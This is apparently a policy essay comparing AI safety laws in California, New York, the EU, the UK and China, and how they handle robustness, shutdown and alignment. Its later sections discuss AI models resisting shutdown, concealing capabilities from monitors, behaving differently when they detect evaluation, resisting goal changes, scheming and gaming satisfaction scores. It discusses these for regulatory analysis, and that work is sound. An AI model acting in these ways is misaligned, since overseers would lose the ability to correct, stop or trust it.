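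Supporters also hope that officials who enforce a single-purpose law will become experts in it. SB 1047's board was to include specialists in weapons, AI safety and the security of critical infrastructure. California's legislature chose not to include such a board in SB 53, which divides the work among the Office of Emergency Services, the Attorney General and the Department of Technology, all of which have many other duties.

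The most practical argument is that a narrow bill can pass. The California Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Bores reports that in New York, nearly every Democrat and a majority of Republicans voted for the RAISE Act. Tran notes that SB 53 won praise from some opponents of SB 1047, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Meta and Google still lobbied against SB 53, and Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly.

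CSIS compared six state bills with European, international and industry frameworks and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. SB 1047, which failed, was about as narrow as SB 53, which passed, so the finding supports modest bills more than narrow ones. It offers little support to a legislator who wants a shutdown duty or a ban on dangerous releases. CSIS also suspects a "lock-in effect", because bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved toward the milder SB 53 once it had passed. This spares companies a patchwork of rules, but it may also have limited how strict state laws become. Illinois, which requires audits, is so far the exception.

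### Frazier and Salib on the RAISE Act

In June 2025, as New York's legislature was passing the RAISE Act, two law professors argued about it in the online journal Lawfare. The bill was then much stricter than the act is now. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

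Frazier (2025) opposed the bill in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, and several of his objections would apply to the same text if Congress had written it. There is no consensus on which protections are "reasonable" or would "appropriately reduce" the risk, so courts would have to decide before researchers had agreed. A developer can't know in advance whether a model with unpredictable properties poses an unreasonable risk, and would probably protect itself by writing ever longer reports, which Frazier calls "accountability theatre." A $10 million fine could put a smaller company out of business but would be a routine expense for a very large one. Too few people are qualified to perform the audits that the draft he examined required.

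His other objections are to state law. State attorneys general are short of staff and might pursue the smallest companies, which have the fewest lawyers. State judges get little training in technical subjects, and their early mistakes could become precedents. If many states passed similar acts, each state's courts might interpret its own differently, and the same company would face separate auditors for different states. Frazier later made a version of this argument to the House Judiciary Committee, drawing on Hamilton and Madison.

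Staffing is a problem for any new law, not only state laws. Frazier himself quotes Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser, who doubts that EU governments in budget crises will choose to spend money on AI regulation. A law that covers more companies will need more staff.

Salib (2025) replied two weeks later in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. Although skeptical of AI regulation in general, he argued that most of Frazier's criticisms would apply to any law, because all statutes contain some vague terms, all regulators are short of money, and any fine hurts a small company more than a large one. He did not claim that the criticisms were false. He wrote that the RAISE Act did better than most laws on these points because it covered only companies spending over $100 million on training, let them choose their own safeguards, and allowed no private lawsuits.

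On federalism, Salib argued that a first state law can't create a patchwork, that other states would find it easier to copy New York's law than to start again, and that Congress could still override state laws if they diverged. He saw no sign that Congress would offer anything better, given the Trump administration's hostility to safety rules. He concluded that rejecting a decent bill in favor of a hypothetical one would mean having no law at all, perhaps for many years.

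Salib's reply works well against the complaints about fines and staffing, but less well against the complaint about unknowable risk. A speed limit is clear, and a driver can check her speed on the speedometer, but nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model poses an "unreasonable risk", which a developer would have to do under a ban on releasing such models. Salib's best answer is that a broad standard has advantages while the right precautions are unknown, because a detailed rule might write the wrong ones into law. This supports choosing a standard over a rule, but the developer still wouldn't know what would satisfy a court.

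Events since then have mostly supported Salib's view of state law. He expected states to copy one another, and New York copied California's text. In February 2026, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that developers were not yet facing the extra burden that advocates of preemption had predicted. Salib was too pessimistic about Congress, where members of both parties have now introduced a frontier AI bill, though it hasn't passed.

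Frazier's objections to the content of the law are also much weaker now, because New York removed the release ban and left audits out of the final act. Courts therefore have less to misread. His point about auditors now applies to Illinois, which has given companies until 2028 to hire one.

### The charge that these laws only require disclosure

Once the strictest duties were gone, critics could complain instead that the law required too little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI. It rates the act "partial" for security, transparency and cooperation, "vague" for safety, accountability, governance, human-centered design and reliability, and "absent" for data stewardship and explainability. The analysis concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions."

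SB 53's low marks for safety and accountability are more serious than its lack of rules on intellectual property in training data. A statute on catastrophic risk has no obvious need for such rules, which would fit more naturally in a general AI law. The safety and accountability marks are low partly because SB 53 has no ban on dangerous releases and no compulsory audits, both of which SB 1047 had. SB 53 also loses marks for human-centered design because it lacks the shutdown requirement that SB 1047 had.

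But the act requires more than "disclosure of intentions." A large developer must "write, implement, comply with," and publish its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't comply. If our San Francisco company promises in its framework not to release a model that passes a certain test for help with bioweapons, and then releases one, it has broken the law even if it disclosed everything. Before SB 53, such a promise was mostly voluntary.

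However, the company writes the commitments it is held to. The act lists the topics that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for the commitments on each topic. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that neither California's act nor the version of New York's that passed in June 2025 explicitly required any specific test. A company could promise only that senior managers will consider the test results before a release, and it would comply even if they considered the results and released the model anyway. The penalty for breaking commitments may even encourage companies to make vague ones, because precise commitments give the Attorney General more to enforce. A developer can also replace a strict promise it regrets if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

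Defenders reply that legislators don't yet know enough to write a minimum standard. Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that the state should first collect information on the risks that appear, because researchers haven't agreed on standards for dangerous behavior. This approach also meets Newsom's demand for empirical evidence. However, an analysis for the California State Assembly quotes a warning that early measures might turn out to be unnecessary, but that if legislators wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

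The defenders' reply depends on the reports containing useful information. The Reason Foundation itself worries that quarterly summaries could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless the Office of Emergency Services analyzes them well. The office will publish its first anonymized, aggregated annual report on incidents in or after January 2027, and it can include only incidents that meet the act's narrow definition. If few qualify, that might mean the models are safe, or only that the act did not require anyone to report near misses.

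Some evidence already suggests that voluntary plans are not enough. CSIS cites an assessment of companies' published safety frameworks by SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. SaferAI found all the frameworks it rated weak or very weak, and the best scored 34 percent. This partly supports the defenders, because outsiders could grade the plans only after the companies had published them. It also weakens the argument for delaying a minimum standard to allow further study.

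In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software, and gave access only to a limited set of vetted organizations. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a competitor with a similar model would have to withhold it only if the competitor's own framework required it.

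## The case for existing law, with a narrow statute only where it fails

Suppose a developer released an AI model and thieves used it to break into a bank's computers. The thieves would be guilty of fraud and computer crimes under laws that predate chatbots. The bank would owe its customers whatever banking law already requires, and it could try to sue the developer for negligence. People who favor existing law think legislators should rely on it for most AI harms and write a new statute only for harms it can't handle.

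### Laws about harms instead of tools

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, calls these older rules "generally applicable law," because they address the harm or the person who caused it, whatever technology that person used. Lawyers also call them technology-neutral. A lender that turns people down because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision. In 2023 Rohit Chopra, then director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." FINRA, which oversees American brokerages, issued a notice on AI that created no new duties and referred firms to existing rules. When lawyers file briefs citing cases that a chatbot made up, courts punish them for professional misconduct, as they would for any other invented case.

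Relying on existing law also leaves each problem with the people who know it best. Wang and colleagues compare copyright with biosecurity. Copyright lawyers have spent decades working out tests for when one work copies another. Biosecurity officials follow the precautionary principle, acting before anyone has proved the danger. General-purpose AI raises problems in both fields, and policymakers using a single AI policy framework could overlook the experts in each.

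A third argument is that definitions of AI quickly become outdated. A compute threshold can miss harmful smaller models, as Newsom objected, and may cover a harmless climate model that needs a lot of computing. It also gives companies a reason to design systems that fall outside it. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which apply to plants altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and bred crops with similar commercial traits that the rules didn't cover. Those crops may be at least as risky as the ones the rules cover. A law that limited harm to health or the environment would have applied to both.

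Cato admits that existing law can fit AI badly. The US Department of Transportation has considered changing its own rules because they may hinder self-driving cars. Agencies might interpret their powers too aggressively, and state laws on privacy or children's online safety could restrict AI heavily without mentioning it. Cato's remedy is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lifts some rules for a limited time, often with other conditions attached, to learn whether those rules are still needed.

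All of these caveats are about too much regulation. A legislator who fears that a model will escape its developer's control worries about too little. Cato's examples of applying existing law don't address that worry, because they involve discrimination, fraud and false court filings, which courts have dealt with for generations.

### Three conditions for an exception

Wang and colleagues accept most of the case for neutral law but allow exceptions. They would let legislators regulate a technology by its technical features only if:

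1. neutral law is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question;
2. the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself or the way someone has configured it;
3. the benefits of the technology-specific rule outweigh its harms.

Nuclear power meets the first condition. A meltdown does such lasting damage that punishing the operator afterward is inadequate, so governments control nuclear materials and prescribe how plants must operate. The paper's example for the second condition is sexual deepfakes of real people, a well-documented harm that image generators make immediate and easy to inflict. A technology-neutral law would punish anyone who makes such an image, while a technology-specific law requiring image generators to include a filter could prevent the image from being made at all. The example for the third condition is facial recognition. Supporters of a ban argue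 that wrongful arrests and mass surveillance far outweigh the technology's uses.

The test restricts technology-specific rules but does not bar every new law. Wang and colleagues think that tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening are similar enough to justify shared rules on fairness and transparency, and they cite Colorado's 2024 AI law as one attempt at such rules. By their reasoning, the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which depend on how people use a system, are easier to defend than its compute threshold.

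### A credit-scoring tool and a frontier model

Laws on lending and discrimination already bind a bank that uses a program to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and regulators can check the program. Its developers can keep some past loans out of the training data and compare the program's predictions with whether those borrowers repaid. An outside evaluator with the same data can repeat the test and see whether the program treats some groups worse than others. Neutral law is therefore practical here, so the program does not meet the first condition for a narrow statute.

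It probably fails the others as well. A wrongful refusal can be serious for a family, but a prejudiced loan officer can cause one too, so the risk doesn't come from the technology. If a statute regulated only neural networks, the bank could switch to another statistical method and keep refusing the same people.

Suppose the bank builds its tool on a frontier model. Lending law still covers the refusals, but the same model might help someone make a pathogen, or might evade its developer's control. Wang and colleagues conclude that these catastrophic risks, unlike the lending ones, call for technology-specific rules that apply in advance. They argue that neutral law mostly applies after the harm, when it may be too late, and that there is little or no history from which to estimate the odds. They also attribute the risk to general-purpose AI, since a credit-scoring program poses no such danger.

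Skeptics can dispute whether the risk is plausible enough. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, but that incident was far from a catastrophe.

Whether a statute meets the third condition depends on what it requires. A duty to publish a safety framework meets it easily, because it costs a few large companies very little. SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases is harder to assess. Wang and colleagues criticize the bill for requiring developers to judge a model's potential for harm before release, because much of the harm depends on who uses the model and how. This criticism is awkward for their own position, since any rule that prevents a catastrophe has to rely on some judgment made in advance. Their test gives legislators a good reason to write a narrow statute, but much less help in deciding how strict to make it.

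Supporters of relying on existing law also suggest considering safeguards outside the AI model. Someone who wants to make a bioweapon needs an idea, a genetic sequence, a living pathogen, and the means to grow, test and spread it. Existing biosecurity rules mainly cover the physical steps, for example through screening of orders for biological materials and licensing of researchers. Because a chatbot can't supply those materials, stricter screening might prevent more harm than a rule about chatbots, and it would work whichever model the attacker used. AI could weaken these barriers by finding recipes that use unrestricted materials. The approach is also less useful against loss of control, because a model wouldn't need biological materials to copy itself to another computer.

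### Why lawsuits may deter too little

In theory, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Legislators then don't need to know which precautions work, because the company has a strong incentive to find out. The theory fails when the company is what economists call "judgment-proof," meaning that it can't pay for the harm it causes.

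Suppose a firm worth $20 billion trains a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. If that harm occurs, the firm goes bankrupt and its victims receive at most a tenth of what they lost. A $500 million safety measure would cut the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. On average, it would prevent $2 billion of harm (1 percent of $200 billion) but save the firm's owners only $200 million (1 percent of $20 billion), so society would gain from the measure and the owners would lose. The prospect of a court awarding victims the full $200 billion wouldn't change the owners' incentive, because they know in advance that they can lose only the firm's $20 billion.

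The victims might also lose in court. Wang and colleagues note that the law generally limits liability to foreseeable harm, which is why telephone makers don't pay for crimes that people plan by phone. If another company has fine-tuned the model, a court must also work out whose changes caused the damage. If the victims in the example had only an even chance of winning, the measure would be worth $100 million to the owners.

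Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered whether real AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI's survival would have depended on whether its investors put in more money or pulled out. The leading startups have grown much larger since then, so $20 billion is now less of a threat to them. But a severe pandemic could cost more than any of these companies owns.

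Trout thinks other problems matter more than bankruptcy. Safety research is expensive, and competitors can use the results for free. Companies are also racing for market share. A disaster at one developer would hurt the reputation of all the others, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident hurt the reputation of the nuclear industry, and the developer responsible would bear only part of that loss. He sees much less of a problem with companies' incentives to prevent small, frequent accidents and faulty products, because a company that sells a bad product also loses customers. His analysis therefore supports relying on existing law for everyday harms but weakens the case for relying on it to prevent catastrophes.

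### Insurance and its limits

One proposed remedy is to make developers buy insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to prevent one. It can inspect companies, charge careless ones more, and refuse to cover any that won't follow certain safety practices. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a company takes less care because someone else will pay. Insurers reduce harm only if their supervision outweighs this effect, and Trout acknowledges that in some industries it hasn't.

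Developers' existing insurance policies probably cover most ordinary claims, such as those over chatbot errors. They almost certainly exclude acts of war, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout proposes a law that would require the major developers to insure specifically against catastrophic risks. He would prefer a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, so that each developer would have money at stake in its rivals' safety. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer it alone owns, since that would leave the risk with the developer.

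The largest amount of cover that one company can buy appears to be about $20 billion. In the invented example, a policy of that size would double the money available to victims, to $40 billion, which is still only a fifth of their losses. The safety measure would now be worth $400 million to the firm and its insurer together, so at $500 million they still wouldn't pay for it. Trout suggests elsewhere that the government could insure the risks that no private company will, and charge each developer according to its risk. Officials would then have to put a price on events that have never happened. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, though he states that it didn't fund the research.)

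An insurance mandate would itself be a narrow AI statute. Legislators would have to define which developers must buy insurance, so they would again face the problem of definitions that supporters of neutral law hoped to avoid.

### The United Kingdom's sector regulators

British governments have made it official policy to rely on existing law. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace this policy through reports and strategies, including a 2022 policy paper that said "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself." A year earlier, the government had admitted that sector regulators might contradict one another or duplicate work. After ChatGPT appeared, it set up what is now the AI Security Institute to study the most advanced models, but it didn't regulate their development. Labour promised to do so when it won power in 2024.

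Ritchie and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI propose that a flexible regulator, working from broad principles, oversee the most advanced AI development. They would deal with discrimination, copyright and AI agents by updating existing legal frameworks. Wang and colleagues reach a very similar position.

Regulators mostly defend the current approach. At least 13 have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In February 2026 several told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that they would prefer a coordinating body to a single AI regulator. They said the Equality Act already gives them most of the powers they need against discrimination, and that their main problem is a lack of money. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its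 chair described as equivalent to a 35 percent cut.

They also conceded that the commission, the data protection regulator and Ofcom (the communications regulator) can't stop a new AI product from being released. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, replied that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Her comparison supports giving someone the power to block a release, but it is weaker support for one regulator covering all AI, because a medicines regulator itself covers one sector and approves each drug for particular conditions.

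The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on September 14, 2026, describes the law as "patchy and confused" and finds that developers can too easily pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. The data protection regulator had told the committee that the problems in its field were not "insurmountable under the current legislation," as Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports. The committee nevertheless called for a comprehensive AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems. It also wants a new regulator and prohibitions that would extend to developing some very powerful AI systems, with the details left to a public consultation.

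The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since proposed a bill devoted to AI safety and security, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A new regulator could pause risky training, require independent checks of developers' safety claims and prohibit a release. The earlier committee agrees that existing law isn't enough, but wants a general AI law rather than a dedicated safety statute.

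The government has committed itself to neither. In a letter of September 23, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) wrote only that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration." In his next statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, on October 12, Narayan (2026) announced no AI bill but said that ministers might instead strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to deal with loss of control and the reporting of near misses. That would be a narrow addition to existing law where it fails. But the bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and water supplies, so the new duties might fall on the organizations that run those services rather than on AI developers.

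In *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) doubt that one body could understand AI in both health care and legal services, and they point out that a new act would take time to draft and implement. They wrote three days after the November 14 deadline for the government's reply to the human rights committee, and still described the reply as forthcoming.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of Parliament on November 30 that people must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says his plans include a cabinet committee on AI and an international agreement under Britain's G20 presidency. He has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with testing. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, and Narayan said in October that they were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.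 The institute has no legal right to this access, so a company could refuse it without breaking the law.

### China's digital laws

China has put AI safety provisions into its digital law instead of passing a general AI act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) begins with the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. Under Article 17, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilize people must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. For that assessment, Article 4 requires the company to show that the model upholds "core socialist values," avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

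In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law, a broad statute from 2016, to add language on AI risk monitoring, risk assessment and security oversight. The details are in technical standards. One recommended standard from April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk and gives specific criteria for testing a model before release.

China's 2023 measures apply only to generative AI, so they are not technology-neutral law. China still shows that a government can require assessment before release without a general AI act or a dedicated safety statute. None of the three British regulators that gave evidence in February has that power.

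But the Chinese assessments mostly address other dangers. Zhang and colleagues find that the rules deal mainly with harmful content and security, and much less with preventing catastrophes. Because the 2023 measures cover services for the public, they also seem to exclude models that a company uses only internally. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

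Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers adopt safety frameworks, much as California does. For now, Chinese companies do most of this work voluntarily. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results.

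## How statutes word robustness, corrigibility and value alignment

A law that required DeepSeek to test whether its models can copy themselves would not ban models that can. The same distinction applies to car brakes. A transport ministry can require every car to stop from highway speed within a set distance, or it can require carmakers to measure the stopping distance and publish it. Under the publishing rule, a carmaker could legally sell a car with terrible brakes if it reported the stopping distance truthfully.

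Some AI statutes require a system to have a property, such as robustness, and others only require the developer to check for it. Many don't mention the property at all. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, adds a duty to report certain failures.

### Robustness

The EU AI Act places its robustness requirement on the system itself. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which a company may achieve with backup systems. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

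The EU AI Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than engineers do. Engineers apply the word to both accidents and attacks, while Article 15 treats accidents as a matter of robustness and attacks as a matter of cybersecurity (Nolte, Rateike and Finck 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). Under the Act, a car's camera has a robustness problem if it fails to recognize a stop sign covered in snow, and a cybersecurity problem if stickers on the sign fool it. The wording is slightly stricter for accidents, because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to them but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this may be because a company has more control over its own product's faults than over attackers.

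It's hard to tell from the EU AI Act how much robustness is enough. "As resilient as possible" seems to require more than an "appropriate level." Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating the stricter phrase as an explanation of the vaguer one, but other articles of the Act require companies to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and allow some risk to remain. The Act also doesn't define how much a system's performance can vary and still count as consistent. Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks, whose development the Commission must "encourage."

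Engineers usually measure robustness by comparing a system's scores on ordinary test data with its scores on altered data. Suppose a company's program looks for tumors in X-rays, and a hospital using it buys a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have a tumor. With the old machine, the program finds 45 of the tumors and correctly clears 940 of the 950 healthy patients, so it's right 98.5 percent of the time. With the new machine, it finds only 30 tumors but clears 945 healthy patients, so it's right 97.5 percent of the time. The company could truthfully report either that accuracy fell by one percentage point or that the share of tumors found fell from 90 percent to 60 percent. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act leaves the choice of metric to the company.

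A standards body could write a specific robustness requirement for an X-ray program. Doctors know that a missed tumor is worse than an unnecessary second scan, and engineers can collect images from every machine on the market, so the standard could require the program to find a certain share of tumors in images from each machine.

Such a standard would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model. Nobody can list everything people will ask it to do, and many of the tasks have no single right answer. The model should give the same answer when someone rewords a question about a drug dose, but it's fine for a reworded request for a bedtime story to produce a different story. An average score over thousands of tasks could also hide a failure on an important one.

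The EU AI Act has no explicit robustness requirement for general-purpose models, even those with systemic risk. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, which covers attacks and theft but not ordinary errors. Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" is a lower standard than "appropriate," and find that the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions use the same word for both. They think robustness may have been left out because of the political negotiations, since lawmakers added general-purpose models late. They also suggest that risks may be easier to assess precisely in a more specific context, though they are discussing cybersecurity, not robustness.

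The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) goes a little further. It requires a signatory's safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure," such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. But it lists "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of risk, so a signatory only has to consider whether the model itself is unreliable.

The Dublin firm that makes the hiring tool must make it robust, although the Lyon company has no matching duty for the AI model inside it. If the tool's rankings change when an applicant uses a different font, the Dublin firm will have to add its own checks or find another model.

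California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set no robustness standard for models. SB 53 requires large developers to protect unreleased weights from theft, but this doesn't make the model more dependable. The omission matters less in these statutes than it would in a general law, because a model that makes mistakes when a prompt contains a typo is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But it could matter a great deal if a safeguard against helping with bioweapons worked in English and failed in Portuguese. Under SB 53, whether the developer has to test for that depends mostly on what it promised in its framework.

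### An off switch and a model that doesn't resist it

Article 14 is the AI Act's nearest equivalent to a corrigibility requirement. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state." A surgical robot that freezes with an instrument inside a patient, for example, is not in a safe state.

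The law requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate," and the provider can leave some of the measures to the business that uses the system. The duty is easy to meet for a hiring tool because a recruiter can ignore the rankings or close the program.

Article 14 specifies what people must be able to do, but not how the system must behave when they try. *Recital 73*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of a passage from the Act's preamble, comes closer to specifying the system's behavior. It refers to built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and to a system that is "responsive to the human operator." A system with both features would be at least partly corrigible. But recitals are not strictly binding, and this one covers only high-risk systems and applies "where appropriate."

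SB 1047 would have applied a shutdown duty to frontier models. Before training one, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown." The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, as long as the developer controlled them. The definition excluded stolen copies and copies that users had downloaded. The developer would also have had to describe in its safety protocol when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

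A strict judge might have decided that a developer lacked the "capability" to shut down a model that kept defeating the switch in tests. But the developer could have satisfied even that judge by showing that it could cut the power to its computers. The developer would then have complied with the law, even though its model was just as inclined to resist.

The later state statutes impose no shutdown duty. SB 53 instead requires developers to assess and report a model's evasion of oversight.

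An off-switch requirement has since reappeared in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider a graduated approach, with milder steps such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving a service that depends on it to a backup.

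After a "covered incident," the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action, including a shutdown, and would then have to verify that it had obeyed. Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. A company that violated an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

Lieu said that powerful AI systems can "even resist human intervention," according to MLex's *US Reps. Lieu, Moran introduce AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026). His bill requires the company to report such resistance as an incident within 15 days, but does not prohibit it. Reportable incidents include sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, and a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The sabotage clause doesn't specify who or what must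 be responsible, so it would presumably also cover an employee who blocked the instruction.

The bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing. A developer whose model resisted shutdown in every laboratory test would have nothing to report, and could keep selling the model if the shutdown switch worked. This exclusion is defensible because developers that had to report every bad result might run fewer tests. But the government might not learn that a model tends to resist shutdown until it has done so in real use.

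A legislature could go further and require that models not resist being stopped, but a developer would struggle to prove compliance. Suppose testers tell a model to stop during 1,000 different tasks, and it stops every time. If those tasks are a fair sample of real use, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. That could still mean nearly 3,000 failures in a million instructions to stop.

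The sample may also be unfair. Samwald and colleagues include a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" among the capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk. A model that recognized a test might suppress the behavior being tested for and resume it elsewhere. The Code therefore requires testers to minimize the risk of deception, using at least state-of-the-art techniques, but no technique yet rules out deception.

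An ordinary off switch is much easier to check. An inspector can have the company press it and see whether the model stops running. The test wouldn't prove that the switch would work against a model that resisted shutdown, but it would catch a company with no working switch.

### Value alignment

No article of the AI Act requires a model to have the right values. Recital 110 mentions "alignment with human intent" in a discussion of systemic risks, and an annex requires providers of the most capable models to document their alignment work where applicable. The Code of Practice is much more specific about alignment.

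One of the Code's appendices lists model "propensities," or behavioral tendencies. They include misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, discriminatory bias, and "harmful resistance to goal modification," which is a failure of corrigibility. The Code treats these as possible sources of systemic risk that a company should consider when working out how its model might cause large-scale harm, but it doesn't prohibit them. Every signatory must assess loss of control, which the Code defines as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model."

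Suppose the Lyon company has signed the Code, and its engineers change the model's goals in 200 tests. In four, the model tries to keep its old goals. The company would have to consider how this could lead to a loss of control, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It would then compare the model with the risk tiers in its safety framework.

The Code requires companies to define those tiers by capabilities and lets them include propensities. The four bad results won't necessarily move the Lyon company's model into the next tier if that tier begins when a model can copy itself to outside computers and this one can't. The company must still conclude that the overall risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and give the AI Office a detailed justification. If it can't, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

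It makes sense to rely on capabilities because testers can usually find out what a model can do more easily than what it would do in a future situation, and because a model that can't copy itself is less dangerous even if it resists correction. But these reasons get weaker as models improve. Once every leading model can copy itself, that capability will no longer distinguish the safer models from the rest, and companies will have to rely on evidence about propensities and safeguards.

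If a statute required models to be "aligned with human values" instead of requiring an assessment, a judge would have to decide whose values counted. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving. The landlord wants the letter to work, the tenant wants to keep her home, and the developer wants to avoid a scandal. Housing law prohibits some threats, but it doesn't settle how harsh a letter the chatbot should write within the law, and reasonable people disagree about that.

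The Code mostly avoids this problem by requiring each developer to state its own intentions. In its report to the AI Office, a signatory must specify the principles its model should follow, how the model should rank different instructions, and which topics it should refuse to discuss. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes this as formalizing an existing practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already written such documents.

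An official can compare the model's behavior with the specification, which is far easier than comparing it with human values in general. But this only tests whether the model does what its developer intends. If the specification required a chatbot to recommend the developer's products in every answer, a chatbot that did so would pass. The Code partly remedies this by listing "disregard for fundamental rights" as an example of misalignment, because EU law defines those rights.

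The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss-of-control scenario also depends on companies' intentions. It covers a system that, outside testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. A customer-service agent that handed out refunds to raise its satisfaction scores might meet this definition, and the company would have to report it. But the agent might simply have miscalculated the refunds, and engineers have no agreed method for telling from a system's behavior which goal it is pursuing. An earlier federal bill raises a similar problem. Its definition of the dangers it addresses includes "scheming behavior," according to an October 2025 report by Biometric Update, a trade news site. Whether a model is scheming depends on its aims as well as its actions.

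Legislators can also write a value judgment into a law without applying it to the model's goals. The text of the FRONTIER Act, posted on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it is enough to ensure that a frontier model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whoever applies this test would have to decide, for example, how much medical progress justifies a small chance of a pandemic, but would not need to know the model's values.

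China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to show that their models uphold "core socialist values," so the government has decided whose values count. Officials can check for those values by reading a model's answers to politically sensitive questions. But a model could give all the approved answers and still pursue an unintended goal when asked to carry out a long task on its own.

### The kind of law or the state of measurement

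The table shows the main duties in the American and European texts. A developer required only to assess a property doesn't automatically break the law by releasing a model that lacks it.

| Legal text | Robustness | Corrigibility | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 (high-risk systems) | System must have it | People must be able to stop the system; only a recital addresses resistance | No requirement |
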